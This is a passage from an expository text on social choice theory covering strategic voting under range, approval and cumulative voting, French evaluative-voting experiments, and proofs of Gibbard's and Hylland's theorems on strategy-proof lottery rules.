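In one equilibrium under approval voting, a third of the voters in each of the 30% groups approve both A and B, and everyone else approves only their favourite, so each alternative gets approval from 40% of the electorate. Voters consider a close race between A and B nine times as likely as one between either of them and C. For A and B supporters, approving their second choice could lose them 1 unit of utility in the more likely race or gain them 9 units in the less likely one, so they are indifferent about doing it.

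Under range voting with scores from 0 to 3, all the A and B supporters could instead give 3 to their favourite and 1 to their second choice. A and B then each average 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2 points per voter, and C averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. All three tie, as they did under approval voting, and the same expectations about close races remain justified. This is an equilibrium in which voters use middle scores, but those scores don't express how much they like their second choice. An honest score for it would be 2.7, and voters give 1 only because they have nothing to gain from any other score.

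The general proof makes the replacement in the other direction. Because the expected gain is linear in the scores, the gain from a ballot like (3, 1, 0) is a weighted average of the gains from (3, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0), with weights of two thirds and one third. If (3, 1, 0) is a best reply, neither of the other ballots can be better, so both must be equally good. Núñez and Laslier therefore reassign two thirds of the voters who cast (3, 1, 0) to (3, 0, 0) and one third to (3, 3, 0). The totals stay the same, so the pivot probabilities can stay the same, and nobody else has a reason to change their vote. Repeating this removes every middle score without affecting who is likely to win. Rescaling then turns the remaining ballots into approval ballots.

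The theorem also applies to cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of points among the alternatives. With two points and three alternatives, (1, 1, 0) is the average of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the only extremal ballots put both points on one alternative. Cumulative voting is therefore equivalent to plurality voting, where each voter names one alternative. Although giving points to one alternative leaves fewer for the others, this limit doesn't elicit intensity when voters can use their points on only one decision. Núñez and Laslier show that in large elections under cumulative or plurality voting, any alternative can win in some equilibrium unless it loses a majority vote against every other alternative.

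Adding ballots to a voting rule therefore matters only if some of them are extremal, meaning that no mixture of the other ballots can reproduce them. Approval voting adds such ballots to plurality voting by letting voters fully support two alternatives, and this can change the equilibria. Adding half-points to approval voting has no effect, because mixtures of existing approval ballots can reproduce the new ones.

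Economists suspected this collapse before there was a general proof. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that adding up normalised utilities is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions for a collective ranking, applied to preferences over lotteries. They also remarked that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters would clearly find that scores of 0 and 1 have the greatest effect, so the rule would seem in practice to be approval voting. Rescaling the submitted scores would not prevent this, because a ballot of zeros and ones already runs from 0 to 1.

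### When a moderate score pays in a small group

Núñez and Laslier give an example of the exception for very small groups, an election with seven voters, three alternatives and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Three voters give 2 points to A and 0 to B and C. One voter gives 2 points to C and 0 to A and B. Two voters have utilities of 0 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, and in equilibrium each gives B 2 points and C the intermediate score of 1. The seventh voter gives C 2 points and gives B 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability.

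The table shows what happens when one of the two B supporters changes their score for C while everyone else keeps their equilibrium scores. A fair draw breaks ties.

| B supporter's score for C | Seventh voter gives B 0 | Seventh voter gives B 1 | Seventh voter gives B 2 | B supporter's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins | A wins | A and B tie | 1.00 |
| 1 | A and C tie | A and C tie | A, B and C tie | 1.11 |
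| 2 | C wins | C wins | C wins | 1.00 |

The middle score is strictly better for the B supporter than either extreme. One point ties C with A, the B supporter's least favorite alternative. A second point puts C ahead of every other alternative, which removes B's only chance of winning. The linear formula fails because the two points have different effects. In a large electorate, voters cannot predict the totals precisely enough to use a single point this way.

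The example shows that exaggeration is not always best in a committee, but it does not show that committee members report honestly. B's supporters get a utility of 6 from B and 1 from C, so their honest score for C would be a third of a point. The extra scores may also matter little to the outcome. According to the related paper *Overstating*, offering more grades in small electorates does not significantly change which alternatives can win.

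### What an approval ballot still reveals about intensity

After the collapse, a voter with a strict ranking of three alternatives decides only whether to support the second choice. Let *u* be that alternative's normalised utility. By the pivot calculation, a voter who ranks A, B, C should approve B if

*u* > *p*(A, B) / [*p*(A, B) + *p*(B, C)].

The ballot thus shows only whether *u* is above a threshold, which is a little information about within-person intensity. Values of 0.7 and 0.95 produce the same ballot if both are above the threshold. Between-person intensity does not affect the ballot, since multiplying all of a voter's utilities by ten leaves the best ballot unchanged.

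Even the comparison with the threshold is hard to interpret, because the threshold depends on what the voter expects. Two people with the same *u* of 0.6 will cast different ballots if one thinks the A–B and B–C races are equally likely to be close and the other thinks the A–B race is twice as likely to be close. Someone reading the ballots would have to know these expectations to infer anything about strength of preference.

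In a large election with reliable polls, the threshold may move all the way to 0 or 1. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, a close race between any given alternative and the front-runner becomes overwhelmingly more likely than a close race between that alternative and any other. The best ballot then follows a simple rule:

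- Approve every alternative you prefer to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner only if you prefer it to the expected runner-up.

A voter needs only a ranking of the candidates to apply this rule. Laslier starts with utilities because the voters face uncertainty, but the sizes of the gaps between those utilities do not affect the resulting vote.

Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, find that strategic ballots reflect strength of preference better in a model where the number of voters is random. Suppose that each voter supports one alternative, and that A and B each expect 40% of the votes and C expects 20%. For C to tie with A for first place, B must also fall short of its expected total, so such a tie is most likely when all three are roughly level. The same holds for a tie between C and B. Neither tie is overwhelmingly more likely than the other,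 so a voter who ranks C second has to weigh how much they like it.

Durand and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections with three alternatives, in which voters adjusted their ballots after repeated polls. About 47% of voters always approved only their favourite, and 18.5% always approved their top two. The remaining 34.3%, whose second choice was not one of the two main contenders, decided whether to approve it based on how much they liked it. Voters whose top two choices were the main contenders approved only their favourite, however slightly they preferred it. The strength of a voter's preference between the two alternatives most likely to win would matter most to the result, but it still has no effect on the ballot.

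### Whether the collapse is a loss

Exaggerated ballots can still elect a Condorcet winner, an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. Laslier proves that this happens in any equilibrium of approval voting without ties. Under the voting rule above, everyone approves exactly one of the front-runner and the runner-up. The front-runner has more approvals, so fewer than half of the voters approve the runner-up. Every other alternative has no more support than the runner-up, and its support is exactly the share of voters who prefer it to the front-runner. So no majority prefers another alternative to the front-runner.

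If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest challenger, the equilibrium is unique and elects the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, approval voting has no equilibrium, because for any announced front-runner there is another alternative that more than half of the voters prefer.

Anyone who mainly wants the majority's choice may count the collapse as an improvement, because honest range voting can reject a Condorcet winner. For a group that wants to take account of intensity, the same fact is the problem. Consider 100 voters, standing for the proportions in a large electorate:

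- 55 have utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C.
- 40 have utilities of 1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for A.
- 5 have utilities of 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C.

| Alternative | Total of honest scores | Approvals when everyone is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5 | 55 |
| B | 94.5 | 45 |
| C | 8 | 40 |

If everyone scores honestly, B wins by a wide margin, because the A supporters like B nearly as much as A and most of the B supporters consider A the worst result. A wins when voters are strategic, because the A supporters expect the race to be between A and B and therefore give B a 0 instead of their honest 0.9.

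How often the two methods disagree depends on the electorate. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) shows that in large populations with certain statistical regularities, approval voting, or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, often picks an alternative with the highest or nearly the highest total utility. In the example, however, one side has stronger preferences than the other, and a group usually wants to measure intensity because it suspects a difference like this.

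Weber calculates the loss for a large electorate with no polls, where each voter's utility for each of three alternatives is drawn independently from a uniform distribution and voters approve every alternative above their own average. Weber scores each rule by its expected utility, with 0% for a random choice and 100% for always picking the alternative with the highest average utility. Approval voting scores 87.5%, compared with 75% for plurality voting and 86.6% for the Borda rule, which gives two points to a voter's first choice and one to the second. Knowing everyone's exact utilities would therefore add only an eighth of the possible gain over a random choice.

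Approval voting also appears to do better than plurality when voters have polls. In simulations by Durand and colleagues, approval voting elected the Condorcet winner in 99.96% of the cases where one existed, and plurality voting did so in 66.1%. They cite an earlier example by Núñez in which approval voting has an equilibrium that elects a different candidate, but their calculations suggest that such cases are rare. They also prove that, when a Condorcet winner exists and utilities for second choices follow the same symmetric distribution in every group, approval voting elects an alternative with above-average total utility in almost every kind of equilibrium. Under the same conditions, a plurality winner's total utility can be little more than half the average.

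These comparisons show that approval voting is a good rule, but not that it weighs intensity of preference. A third of the simulated voters cast ballots that depended on intensity, yet the winner was almost always the alternative that would have won on rankings alone.

The calculations so far assume that every voter is strategic. If only some are, range voting gives them more influence than it gives honest voters. On a scale from 0 to 10, an A supporter in the 100-voter example who honestly scores A at 10 and B at 9 adds one point to A's margin over B, while one who scores B at 0 adds ten. If everyone is honest, B wins by 945 to 575. If at least 42 of the 55 A supporters score B at 0 instead, A wins, so the result depends on how many voters exaggerate.

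## How much voters exaggerate in practice

Game theory predicts that strategic voters will use only the top and bottom of a scoring scale, but not how many voters will be strategic. The most direct evidence comes from France, where a team of economists has run unofficial range votes (which they call evaluative voting) alongside presidential elections.

### Range voting at French polling stations

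*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment held on 22 April 2012, during the first round of the French presidential election. Researchers invited 4,319 people at five polling stations to vote again under different rules, and 2,340 agreed. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. Scores ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Etienne, from −1 to 1 in Louvigny and from 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

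In Strasbourg, 42% of the scores were 0, including candidates left blank, only 3% were 20, and more than half lay in between. If every participant had voted strategically, all the scores would have been 0 or 20. Participants across the three towns approved about a quarter of the candidates on average, so if everyone had treated the scale as approval voting, roughly a quarter of the scores would have been 20.

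In 2017 the team repeated the exercise at two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, with 661 usable ballots, and two in Strasbourg, with 1,016. They assigned the scales at random within each town, so differences in scoring between scales could no longer be due to the town (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020, *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*). The table shows how participants in Hérouville scored the eleven candidates.

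| | Scores from 0 to 3 | Scores from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ballots | 350 | 311 |
| Ballots with only top and bottom scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| The same, counting only the five main candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used the full range of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The third row is the best test of the theory, because a strategic voter has no reason to care what score a hopeless candidate gets. Even there, fewer than one ballot in five fits the prediction on the shorter scale, and fewer than one in ten on the longer one. Some of those ballots probably came from honest voters with extreme opinions. But the count misses strategic voters who thought only two or three of the five could win and scored the rest as they pleased, as well as voters who exaggerated without going all the way to the end of the scale.

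Lengthening the scale made little difference to the results. Jean-Luc Mélenchon came first among the Hérouville participants under approval voting and on both score scales. Little-known candidates gained slightly. François Asselineau's average, for example, rose from 5% of the maximum under approval voting to 9% with scores from 0 to 5.

Negative numbers had a larger effect. In Strasbourg, some participants used scores from 0 to 2 and others from −1 to 1. A strategic voter would treat these scales identically, since adding 1 to every score cannot change who wins. Yet after 1 was added to the scores on the second scale, the average for Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, was 0.37, compared with 0.14 on the first. Benoît Hamon's was 1.28, compared with 1.09, which put him narrowly ahead of Mélenchon in the second sample. Marine Le Pen's average barely differed. Blanks counted as the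 lowest score on both scales, so they cannot explain the gap. Many voters seem to have been reluctant to give a negative score to someone they did not know or did not dislike.

### Why unofficial ballots give weak incentives

The participants had already cast their official votes, and the experimental ballots did not elect anyone. The researchers asked people to treat the exercise as a real election, but participants lost nothing by honestly giving a rival 3 out of 5. Participation was voluntary, and in 2012 conservative voters took part less often than others.

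The campaign had also prepared voters for a different voting system. No party had advised its supporters on how to score its opponents, and voters had no range-voting results to learn from. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if the rule became official, because the media and the parties would discuss how to use it.

Making the vote official might not by itself change how people vote very much, though. A single ballot almost never decides a national election, so voters who enjoy expressing their opinions would still lose very little by doing so. The French results probably still understate how much voters would exaggerate after a few real campaigns, because they come from people using the rule for the first time.

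### Strategic scores, sincere scores and habits of marking

An extreme score does not show why a voter gave it. Among Hérouville participants who did not approve Le Pen, only 7% gave her an intermediate score on either scale. For Emmanuel Macron, the figures were 40% on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer one. People who detested Le Pen would give her 0 honestly, but people who disliked her only moderately would also give her 0 if they wanted to stop her.

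Moderate scores are ambiguous too. Baujard and colleagues describe two honest ways to use a scale. A voter can normalise, giving the best candidate on the ballot the top score and the worst the bottom score, or can compare the candidates with an imaginary perfect candidate and an imaginary terrible one, and may then give nobody the top score. The second method would explain why 35% of the ballots using a 0 to 5 scale did not cover the full range. Nearly all of the voters who cast those ballots gave at least one candidate a 0 but gave nobody a 5.

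These two voters have different amounts of influence, even though neither is exaggerating. A voter may use a narrow range of scores because they care less about the result or because they are a strict marker, and the ballot looks the same in both cases.

The 2017 experiment assigned scales at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and it can detect differences in how people use the scales. The 2012 comparison is weaker because each scale went to a different town and the researchers had to reweight the ballots. Neither experiment can show whether a particular voter lied, since neither has an independent measure of what the voter wanted. The approval ballots help only partly, because voters may have filled them in strategically too.

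### Laboratory elections with money at stake

In a laboratory, researchers can set participants' preferences by paying them according to who wins. *La question du vote* (Igersheim, Baujard and Laslier, 2016) reviews a series of such experiments. In one design, 21 participants each receive a position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stand at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each participant earns 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for each unit of distance between their position and the winner's. The group holds four or five elections in a row with the same positions and sees the result after each.

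A participant at position 12 would earn 9 from the candidate at 1, 14 from the one at 6, 18 from those at 10 and 14, and 13 from the one at 19. Rescaling these earnings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 20 gives honest scores of about 0, 11, 20, 20 and 9. If this participant gives the candidate at 6 a 0, the researchers can see that the score does not honestly reflect the earnings.

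Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, used this design to study approval voting, plurality voting and two other systems. Strategic theory predicted individual ballots very well under approval and plurality voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is much harder to work out. They concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is not too demanding. If so, people should also vote strategically under range voting, since the best range ballot is no harder to find than the best approval ballot.

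Experiments with the same design also tested scores from 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20. The central candidate won 67% of the 45 elections on the first scale and 53% of the 15 elections on each of the others, compared with 50% of 45 under approval voting. The candidates at either end of the line never won. These results are compatible with the theorem that range and approval voting are strategically equivalent, but they are a weak test of it because the samples are small and the middle candidates would do well under many rules.

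*Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compared laboratory ballots with those from the 2012 election. Paid participants used the different scales in similar ways, while voters at the polling stations did not. This supports the view that negative numbers matter because of what they seem to imply about a real politician. However, some laboratory ballots also contradicted strict rationality, so paying participants does not remove every moderate score. A wish to express oneself might explain such ballots in the field, but it is hard to see what anyone would want to express about a point on a line.

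Experience appears to make voting more strategic. In repeated plurality elections, sincere voting explained the ballots less well than strategic voting or a simple rule of voting for one's favorite among the candidates with a chance of winning. Under approval voting, the central candidate, who was the Condorcet winner, won 61% of the last elections in each series, compared with 50% of elections overall.

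Information about other voters also affects how people vote. In a 1996 experiment by Forsythe, Rietz, Myerson and Weber, described by Igersheim and colleagues, eight voters in each group of 14 were evenly divided between two similar candidates, and six supported a third who would lose a two-way vote against either rival. Polls helped the divided majority to coordinate. The third candidate won 26% of plurality elections without a poll and 20% with one. Under approval voting, the figures were 19% and 15%.

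Kube and Puppe measured individual dishonesty more directly in 2009, although they used the rank-based Borda rule. In each group of three, one member had information about the other two and could gain by ranking the likely winner last. About 75% of the uninformed members voted sincerely, compared with 31% of the informed ones. The informed members found the profitable lie about half the time when they knew how the others had voted, but 13% of the time when they knew only the others' preferences. Exaggerating a score takes less ingenuity than finding this lie, so dishonesty may be more common under range voting.

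### How often exaggeration could change the winner

Even widespread exaggeration would matter little if it rarely affected who won. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) used computer simulations to estimate how often it could change the winner. Each simulation first finds the winner when all ballots are honest. It then checks whether the voters who prefer another candidate to the winner could make that candidate win by changing their ballots while everyone else stays honest. Under range voting, these voters give their candidate the maximum score and all others the minimum.

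Honest range ballots in the simulations are normalised to run from 0 to 1, and honest approval ballots approve every candidate above the voter's average. The preferences come from three sources. The first is 21,474 American survey responses from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The second places 99 voters and the candidates at random in a space of four political issues, where voters prefer candidates close to them. The third draws each of 99 voters' utilities independently at random. The table shows the percentage of elections in which a group of voters could change the result to its advantage.

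| Rule | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 6 candidates | Issue space, 3 candidates | Issue space, 6 candidates | Random, 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 58.7 | 92.8 | 46.9 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| Approval voting | 57.8 | 88.2 | 47.2 | 85.1 | 98.6 |
| Borda rule | 55.3 | 92.1 | 44.9 | 90.9 | 99.0 |
| Plurality voting | 28.9 | 69.6 | 21.2 | 73.6 | 95.1 |
| Two-round runoff | 3.0 | 27.6 | 3.2 | 35.8 | 16.0 |
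| Instant runoff | 3.1 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.0 |

Range voting is among the most vulnerable rules in every column. Voters whose favourite is the challenger can still help that candidate by lowering their scores for the honest winner, whereas under plurality voting they already give the challenger all the support a ballot allows. In the issue space with three candidates, lowering the honest winner's score to the minimum changed the result in 37% of elections, while raising the challenger's score to the maximum did so in only 12%. This strategy would eliminate intermediate scores like those that many French voters gave Macron without approving him.

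These figures measure how often a group of voters could gain by lying, and Green-Armytage treats how likely they are to do so as a separate question. The groups can be large, and the simulations do not let opposing voters respond. Behue, Favardin and Lepelley ran Borda elections with paid participants, in which one voter could gain by lying. The result was the same as under honest voting 41% of the time when nobody could counter the lie, and 71% of the time when another voter could counter it.

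### When only some voters exaggerate

A supporter of range voting could reply that the French ballots are encouraging. If most people score honestly, out of habit or because they like to say what they think, their scores still contain information about strength of preference.

This is partly true when exaggeration is equally common on all sides. In the earlier example, sixty voters mildly support A, forty strongly support B, and honest scores elect B. If the same share of each side exaggerates fully, B still wins until that share reaches about 23%.

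Exaggeration becomes a problem when one side does it more than the other. Suppose 60 voters honestly score A at 4 and B at 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and 40 voters honestly give the reverse scores. The two sides care equally, and A has more supporters.

| Who exaggerates | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 320 | 280 | A |
| Everybody | 300 | 200 | A |
| All 40 B supporters | 240 | 320 | B |
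| 14 of the 40 B supporters | 292 | 294 | B |

In this example, each strategic voter counts as much as two and a half honest ones. B wins even though it has fewer supporters and they care no more than their opponents do. If everyone had exaggerated, all voters would have had the same weight, so a vote in which only some people exaggerate can be less fair than one in which everyone does.

Exaggeration could easily be uneven in a real election, since one party may explain the tactic to its supporters while another does not. In Hérouville, on the scale from 0 to 5, 73% of those who approved Macron gave him an intermediate score, compared with 58% of those who approved François Fillon. This may reflect lukewarm support rather than honesty, but either way a smaller share of Macron's supporters gave him the top score.

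Sylvain Spinelli, the president of a French association that campaigns for range voting, has defended such differences as a free choice. Baujard and colleagues discuss his view that people who avoid the ends of the scale are abstaining a little and letting others decide. This fairly describes voters who know that moderate scores reduce their influence. But Spinelli also accepts that some voters may confuse the ballot with school marking, where a teacher has no reason to use only the extremes, and those voters lose influence without choosing to.

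A shorter scale gives voters less room to exaggerate, but it records less about how strongly they feel. Under approval voting, every ballot that approves only one of A and B changes the gap between them by one vote, whether the voter is honest or strategic.

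## Hylland's theorem on rules that use lotteries

Under range voting, a change in one voter's scores can change the winner, make or break a tie, or have no effect. A rule that chooses by lottery can respond in smaller steps. If Ann reports that she likes her second choice a little more, the rule could raise that alternative's probability by one percentage point and lower her favourite's by the same amount. By making the stronger report, she would give up some chance of getting her favourite, as she gives up money under the Clarke rule.

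The two-lottery rule of Ehlers and colleagues is strategy-proof and responds to how strongly a person prefers one alternative to another. But it deals with one person at a time, and that person never has more than a 1/4 chance of getting their favourite. A group would want to combine such choices for all its members and still be certain to choose an alternative if they all rank it first.

### Gibbard's theorem for rankings

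Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use chance but ask people only for rankings without ties. He gives three examples of strategy-proof rules, all of which he considers unattractive:

- Draw one ballot at random and choose the alternative at the top of it.
- Draw two alternatives at random and use everyone's rankings to hold a majority vote between them.
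- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule that uses lotteries is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of one-person rules and two-alternative rules. In a one-person ("unilateral") rule, only one person's ballot can affect the lottery. In a two-alternative ("duple") rule, only two fixed alternatives can ever win. These mixtures fall short of a rule that picks out the best alternatives in a sensible way and uses chance only to break ties.

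The proof begins with what happens when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on their ballot. Suppose Ann ranks A, B, C, D and swaps B and C. Under a strategy-proof rule, this can move probability only between B and C. If the swap raised the combined probability of A, B and C at D's expense, Ann would gain by misstating her ranking if she valued those three almost equally and D far less. If it lowered their combined probability, a voter with similar strengths of preference but the true ranking A, C, B, D would gain by reporting A, B, C, D. The same reasoning shows that A's probability cannot change.

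Gibbard then shows that the probability that moves between B and C is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on how the other people rank B against C, and the second depends only on Ann's own ranking. Parts of the first kind make up a two-alternative rule for B and C, and parts of the second kind make up a one-person rule for Ann.

If there are at least three alternatives, adding unanimity leaves only random dictatorship, a mixture of dictatorships that each have a fixed probability. When everyone ranks A first, every rule in the mixture has to choose A for certain. A rule confined to two alternatives cannot meet this requirement when everyone ranks a third one first. A one-person rule for Ann ignores all the other ballots, so it must choose A whenever she ranks A first. The same holds for every alternative, so the rule makes Ann a dictator.

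A year later, Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended the mixture result to any kind of ballot that each person can fill in in only finitely many ways, provided that each person always has a best way to do so. This covers whole-number scores from 0 to 100. With such ballots, a one-person rule can respond to within-person intensity, for example by letting Ann choose between two lotteries, but unanimity excludes such a rule for the same reason as before. The result does not cover reports in which a utility can be any number between 0 and 1.

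### What Hylland proved

Hylland (1980), in *Strategy proofness of voting procedures with lotteries as outcomes and infinite sets of strategies*, removed that limit. Suppose there are three or more alternatives and each person has a unique favourite. Each person reports a normalised utility for every alternative, and the rule turns these reports into a lottery. Hylland proved that such a rule is strategy-proof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

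Each person i has a weight βᵢ that does not depend on the reports. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, but they may be unequal. The probability of an alternative is the sum of the weights of the people who put it first. So the numbers people submit affect the outcome only by showing which alternative each person puts first.

Hylland's theorem excludes within-person intensity as well as between-person intensity. Ehlers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but they needed to assume uniform continuity, which is hard to defend. Hylland's theorem assumes unanimity, which almost any group would accept, and does not require continuity.

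The paper is part of Hylland's doctoral dissertation. In *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) call it important and regret that it remained unpublished. In the abstract, Hylland uses the ex post Pareto condition, which is stronger than unanimity and requires that the rule never choose an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers to it. According to Dutta and colleagues, his proof uses a version of citizens' sovereignty, which broadly requires that the group can bring about any alternative by some combination of reports.

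Under a strategy-proof rule, unanimity follows if some combination of reports makes A certain. We can replace those reports one at a time with honest reports from people who put A first. Each of these people could have kept A certain by submitting the old report, so their honest report must keep it certain too.

### A compromise rule that fails

A random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite, however much people like it. With two people and three alternatives, an obvious remedy is to choose the remaining alternative when their favourites differ and both rate it above 0.5. If they share a favourite, it wins. In all other cases, a coin toss decides between their favourites.

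Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for C, 0.9 for A and 0 for B, and Bob's are 1 for B, 0.6 for C and 0 for A. The table shows what happens when Bob is honest.

| Ann's report | Alternative that is nobody's reported favourite | Result | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: C 1, A 0.9, B 0 | A, which Bob rates at 0 | Coin toss between C and B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| False: A 1, C 0.9, B 0 | C, which they rate at 0.9 and 0.6 | C for certain | 1 | 0.6 |

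By exchanging the scores of her top two alternatives, Ann passes off her favourite as a compromise and doubles her expected utility.

Ann's lie raises the total normalised utility from 1.3 to 1.6. The rule could get the same result without her lie by choosing C whenever both people rate it above 0.5, even if it is somebody's favourite. But then Bob would do better to report 0.4 for C instead of 0.6, because that would bring back the coin toss, which is worth 0.8 to him. An even chance of a favourite worth 1 and an alternative worth *x* has a higher expected utility than *x* for certain whenever *x* is below 1.

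A designer could also keep the original rule but give the compromise only a small chance. Suppose it gets 5% and the two reported favourites get 47.5% each. Ann's lie would then be worth 0.475 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. But if she valued A at 0.99, the lie would be worth about 0.52. In general, if the compromise gets a chance of *q*, the lie benefits anyone in Ann's position who values A at more than (1 − 2*q*)/(1 − *q*). That threshold is below 1 for every positive *q*, so there are always possible preferences for which lying is beneficial.

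### The proof for two people

Dutta and colleagues' proof relies on near-ties like this one. Suppose Ann's favourite is A, and Bob's utilities are 1 for B, 1 − η for A and at most 0.5 for everything else, where η is a small positive number. Bob could get A for certain by claiming it as his favourite, since Ann also puts it first and the rule is unanimous. That would be worth 1 − η to him, so his honest report must be worth at least as much. If *r* is the total probability of all the alternatives other than A and B, his honest report is worth at most (1 − *r*) + 0.5*r*, so *r* is at most 2η. When η is 0.01, A and B share at least 98% of the probability, and their combined share approaches 100% as η shrinks to zero.

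In this limit, A's chance can depend on Ann's report only through her favourite. Suppose that one report with A at the top gave A a 40% chance and another gave it 60%. Since B gets nearly all the rest, anyone whose favourite is A would submit the second report, whatever they thought of the other alternatives. So the two chances must be equal.

The proof also requires A's share to be the same whether Ann or Bob has the near-tie. Dutta and colleagues originally argued for this by giving both people near-ties and shrinking the two gaps to zero, first in one order and then in the other. But the limit can depend on the order. For example, *x*/(*x* + *y*) tends to 1 if *y* goes to zero first and to 0 if *x* does. In an erratum to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) credit John Hegeman of Stanford University with finding the mistake.

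The erratum repairs half of the step by showing that A's share cannot be larger when Ann has a near-tie. If it were, Ann would pretend to have a near-tie when she had none. To prove that the share is not smaller either, Dutta and colleagues had to add an assumption, for example that an alternative everyone ranks last gets no probability.

The ex post Pareto condition in Hylland's abstract is enough to close the gap. If both people rank A and B in their top two places, both prefer A to each of the remaining alternatives, so A and B share all the probability whether or not there are near-ties. A strategy-proof rule for two alternatives can use only the direction of each person's preference, so A has the same probability for all such reports. Hylland's earlier proof and Nandeibam's independent one, which assumes only unanimity, also establish the theorem.

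Let λ be the share of probability that goes to Ann's favourite. This share must be the same whichever alternatives the two people favour. Suppose it were 60% when Ann wants A and Bob wants B, but 50% when Ann wants C and Bob wants B. Let Ann put C first, with A almost level and B at 0, and let Bob put B first, with C almost level. An honest report is worth about 0.5 to Ann. If she claims that A is her favourite and B a very close second, A gets about 60%, which is worth almost 0.6 to her. She would gain by lying, so her share for C must be at least as large as her share for A. The same argument with A and C exchanged shows that the two shares are equal. Similar comparisons cover changes in Bob's favourite, and with at least three alternatives, they together show that λ is the same for every possible pair of favourites.

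This step fails with only two alternatives. A rule that chooses A unless both people prefer B is strategy-proof and unanimous, but it gives Ann her way when she wants A and Bob wants B, and not when she wants B and Bob wants A.

It remains to show that a compromise gets no probability, which is easiest to see with three alternatives. Suppose Ann puts A first, Bob puts B first and C has some chance of winning. If either of them raises their utility for C and changes nothing else, C's probability cannot fall. The old and new reports differ only in C's utility, so if the higher utility led to a smaller chance of C, someone whose true utilities matched one report would gain by submitting the other. C therefore still has a positive probability when Ann and Bob both value it almost as much as their favourites. Call the probabilities of A, B and C then *a*, *b* and *c*.

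Now replace Ann with someone who puts C first, has A almost level with it and values B at 0. Against the same Bob, her honest report gives C a probability of about λ and B the rest, so it is worth about λ. If she submits the previous Ann's report, she gets A or C with a total probability of *a* + *c*, and she likes them almost equally. To remove the temptation, the rule must satisfy

λ ≥ *a* + *c*.

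The same argument for Bob gives

1 − λ ≥ *b* + *c*.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ *a* + *b* + 2*c*. Since *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, the right-hand side equals 1 + *c*, so *c* must be zero. For example, if the rule gave C a 10% chance and A and B 45% each, the new Ann could get 0.55 by telling the same lie that worked against the compromise rule, and a Bob who put C first could do the same. At least one of them would gain by lying, because their honest shares add up to only 1.

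A and B therefore share all the probability whenever Ann puts A first and Bob puts B first. Ann can bring A's probability as close to λ as she likes by reporting a near-tie, and Bob can likewise bring B's as close as he likes to 1 − λ. Honest reports cannot give either of them less, and the two shares add up to 1, so they get exactly these shares. The rule is therefore a random dictatorship that picks Ann with probability λ.

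### From two people to larger groups

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy use a strategy-proof and unanimous rule. If Ann and Bob always submit identical reports, the rule becomes one for two participants, the pair and Cy. The pair cannot gain by lying, because its members could switch to the false report one at a time, and neither switch can help someone with the preferences they share. By the two-person result, the pair and Cy have fixed weights, say 2/3 and 1/3.

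Next, let Ann and Bob report differently while Cy's report stays the same. Dutta and colleagues show that Cy's favourite still gets a probability of at least 1/3. Subtracting that third from the lottery and scaling up the remainder leaves a rule for Ann and Bob. This rule is again strategy-proof and unanimous, so it must divide the remaining 2/3 between them in fixed shares.

Cy's report cannot affect those shares. If it could, a Cy who shared Ann's favourite and ranked Bob's last would choose whichever report gave Ann a larger share. All three people therefore have fixed weights, and the same steps extend the result to four people and so on.

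Hylland and Nandeibam both start with groups instead of individuals. Suppose everyone in a group puts A first, everyone outside it puts B first, and for every other alternative there is one that everybody prefers to it. The probability of A then measures the group's power. They prove that this power does not depend on which alternatives are in dispute, and that if two separate groups join together, their power is the sum of what each had before. The power of any group is therefore the sum of its members' individual weights.

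### A second choice that cannot win

Dutta and colleagues use an example with 1,000 people and 1,001 alternatives to show how bad random dictatorship can be. Each person has a different favourite, and the one remaining alternative is everybody's second choice. This shared second choice has no chance of winning under any random dictatorship.

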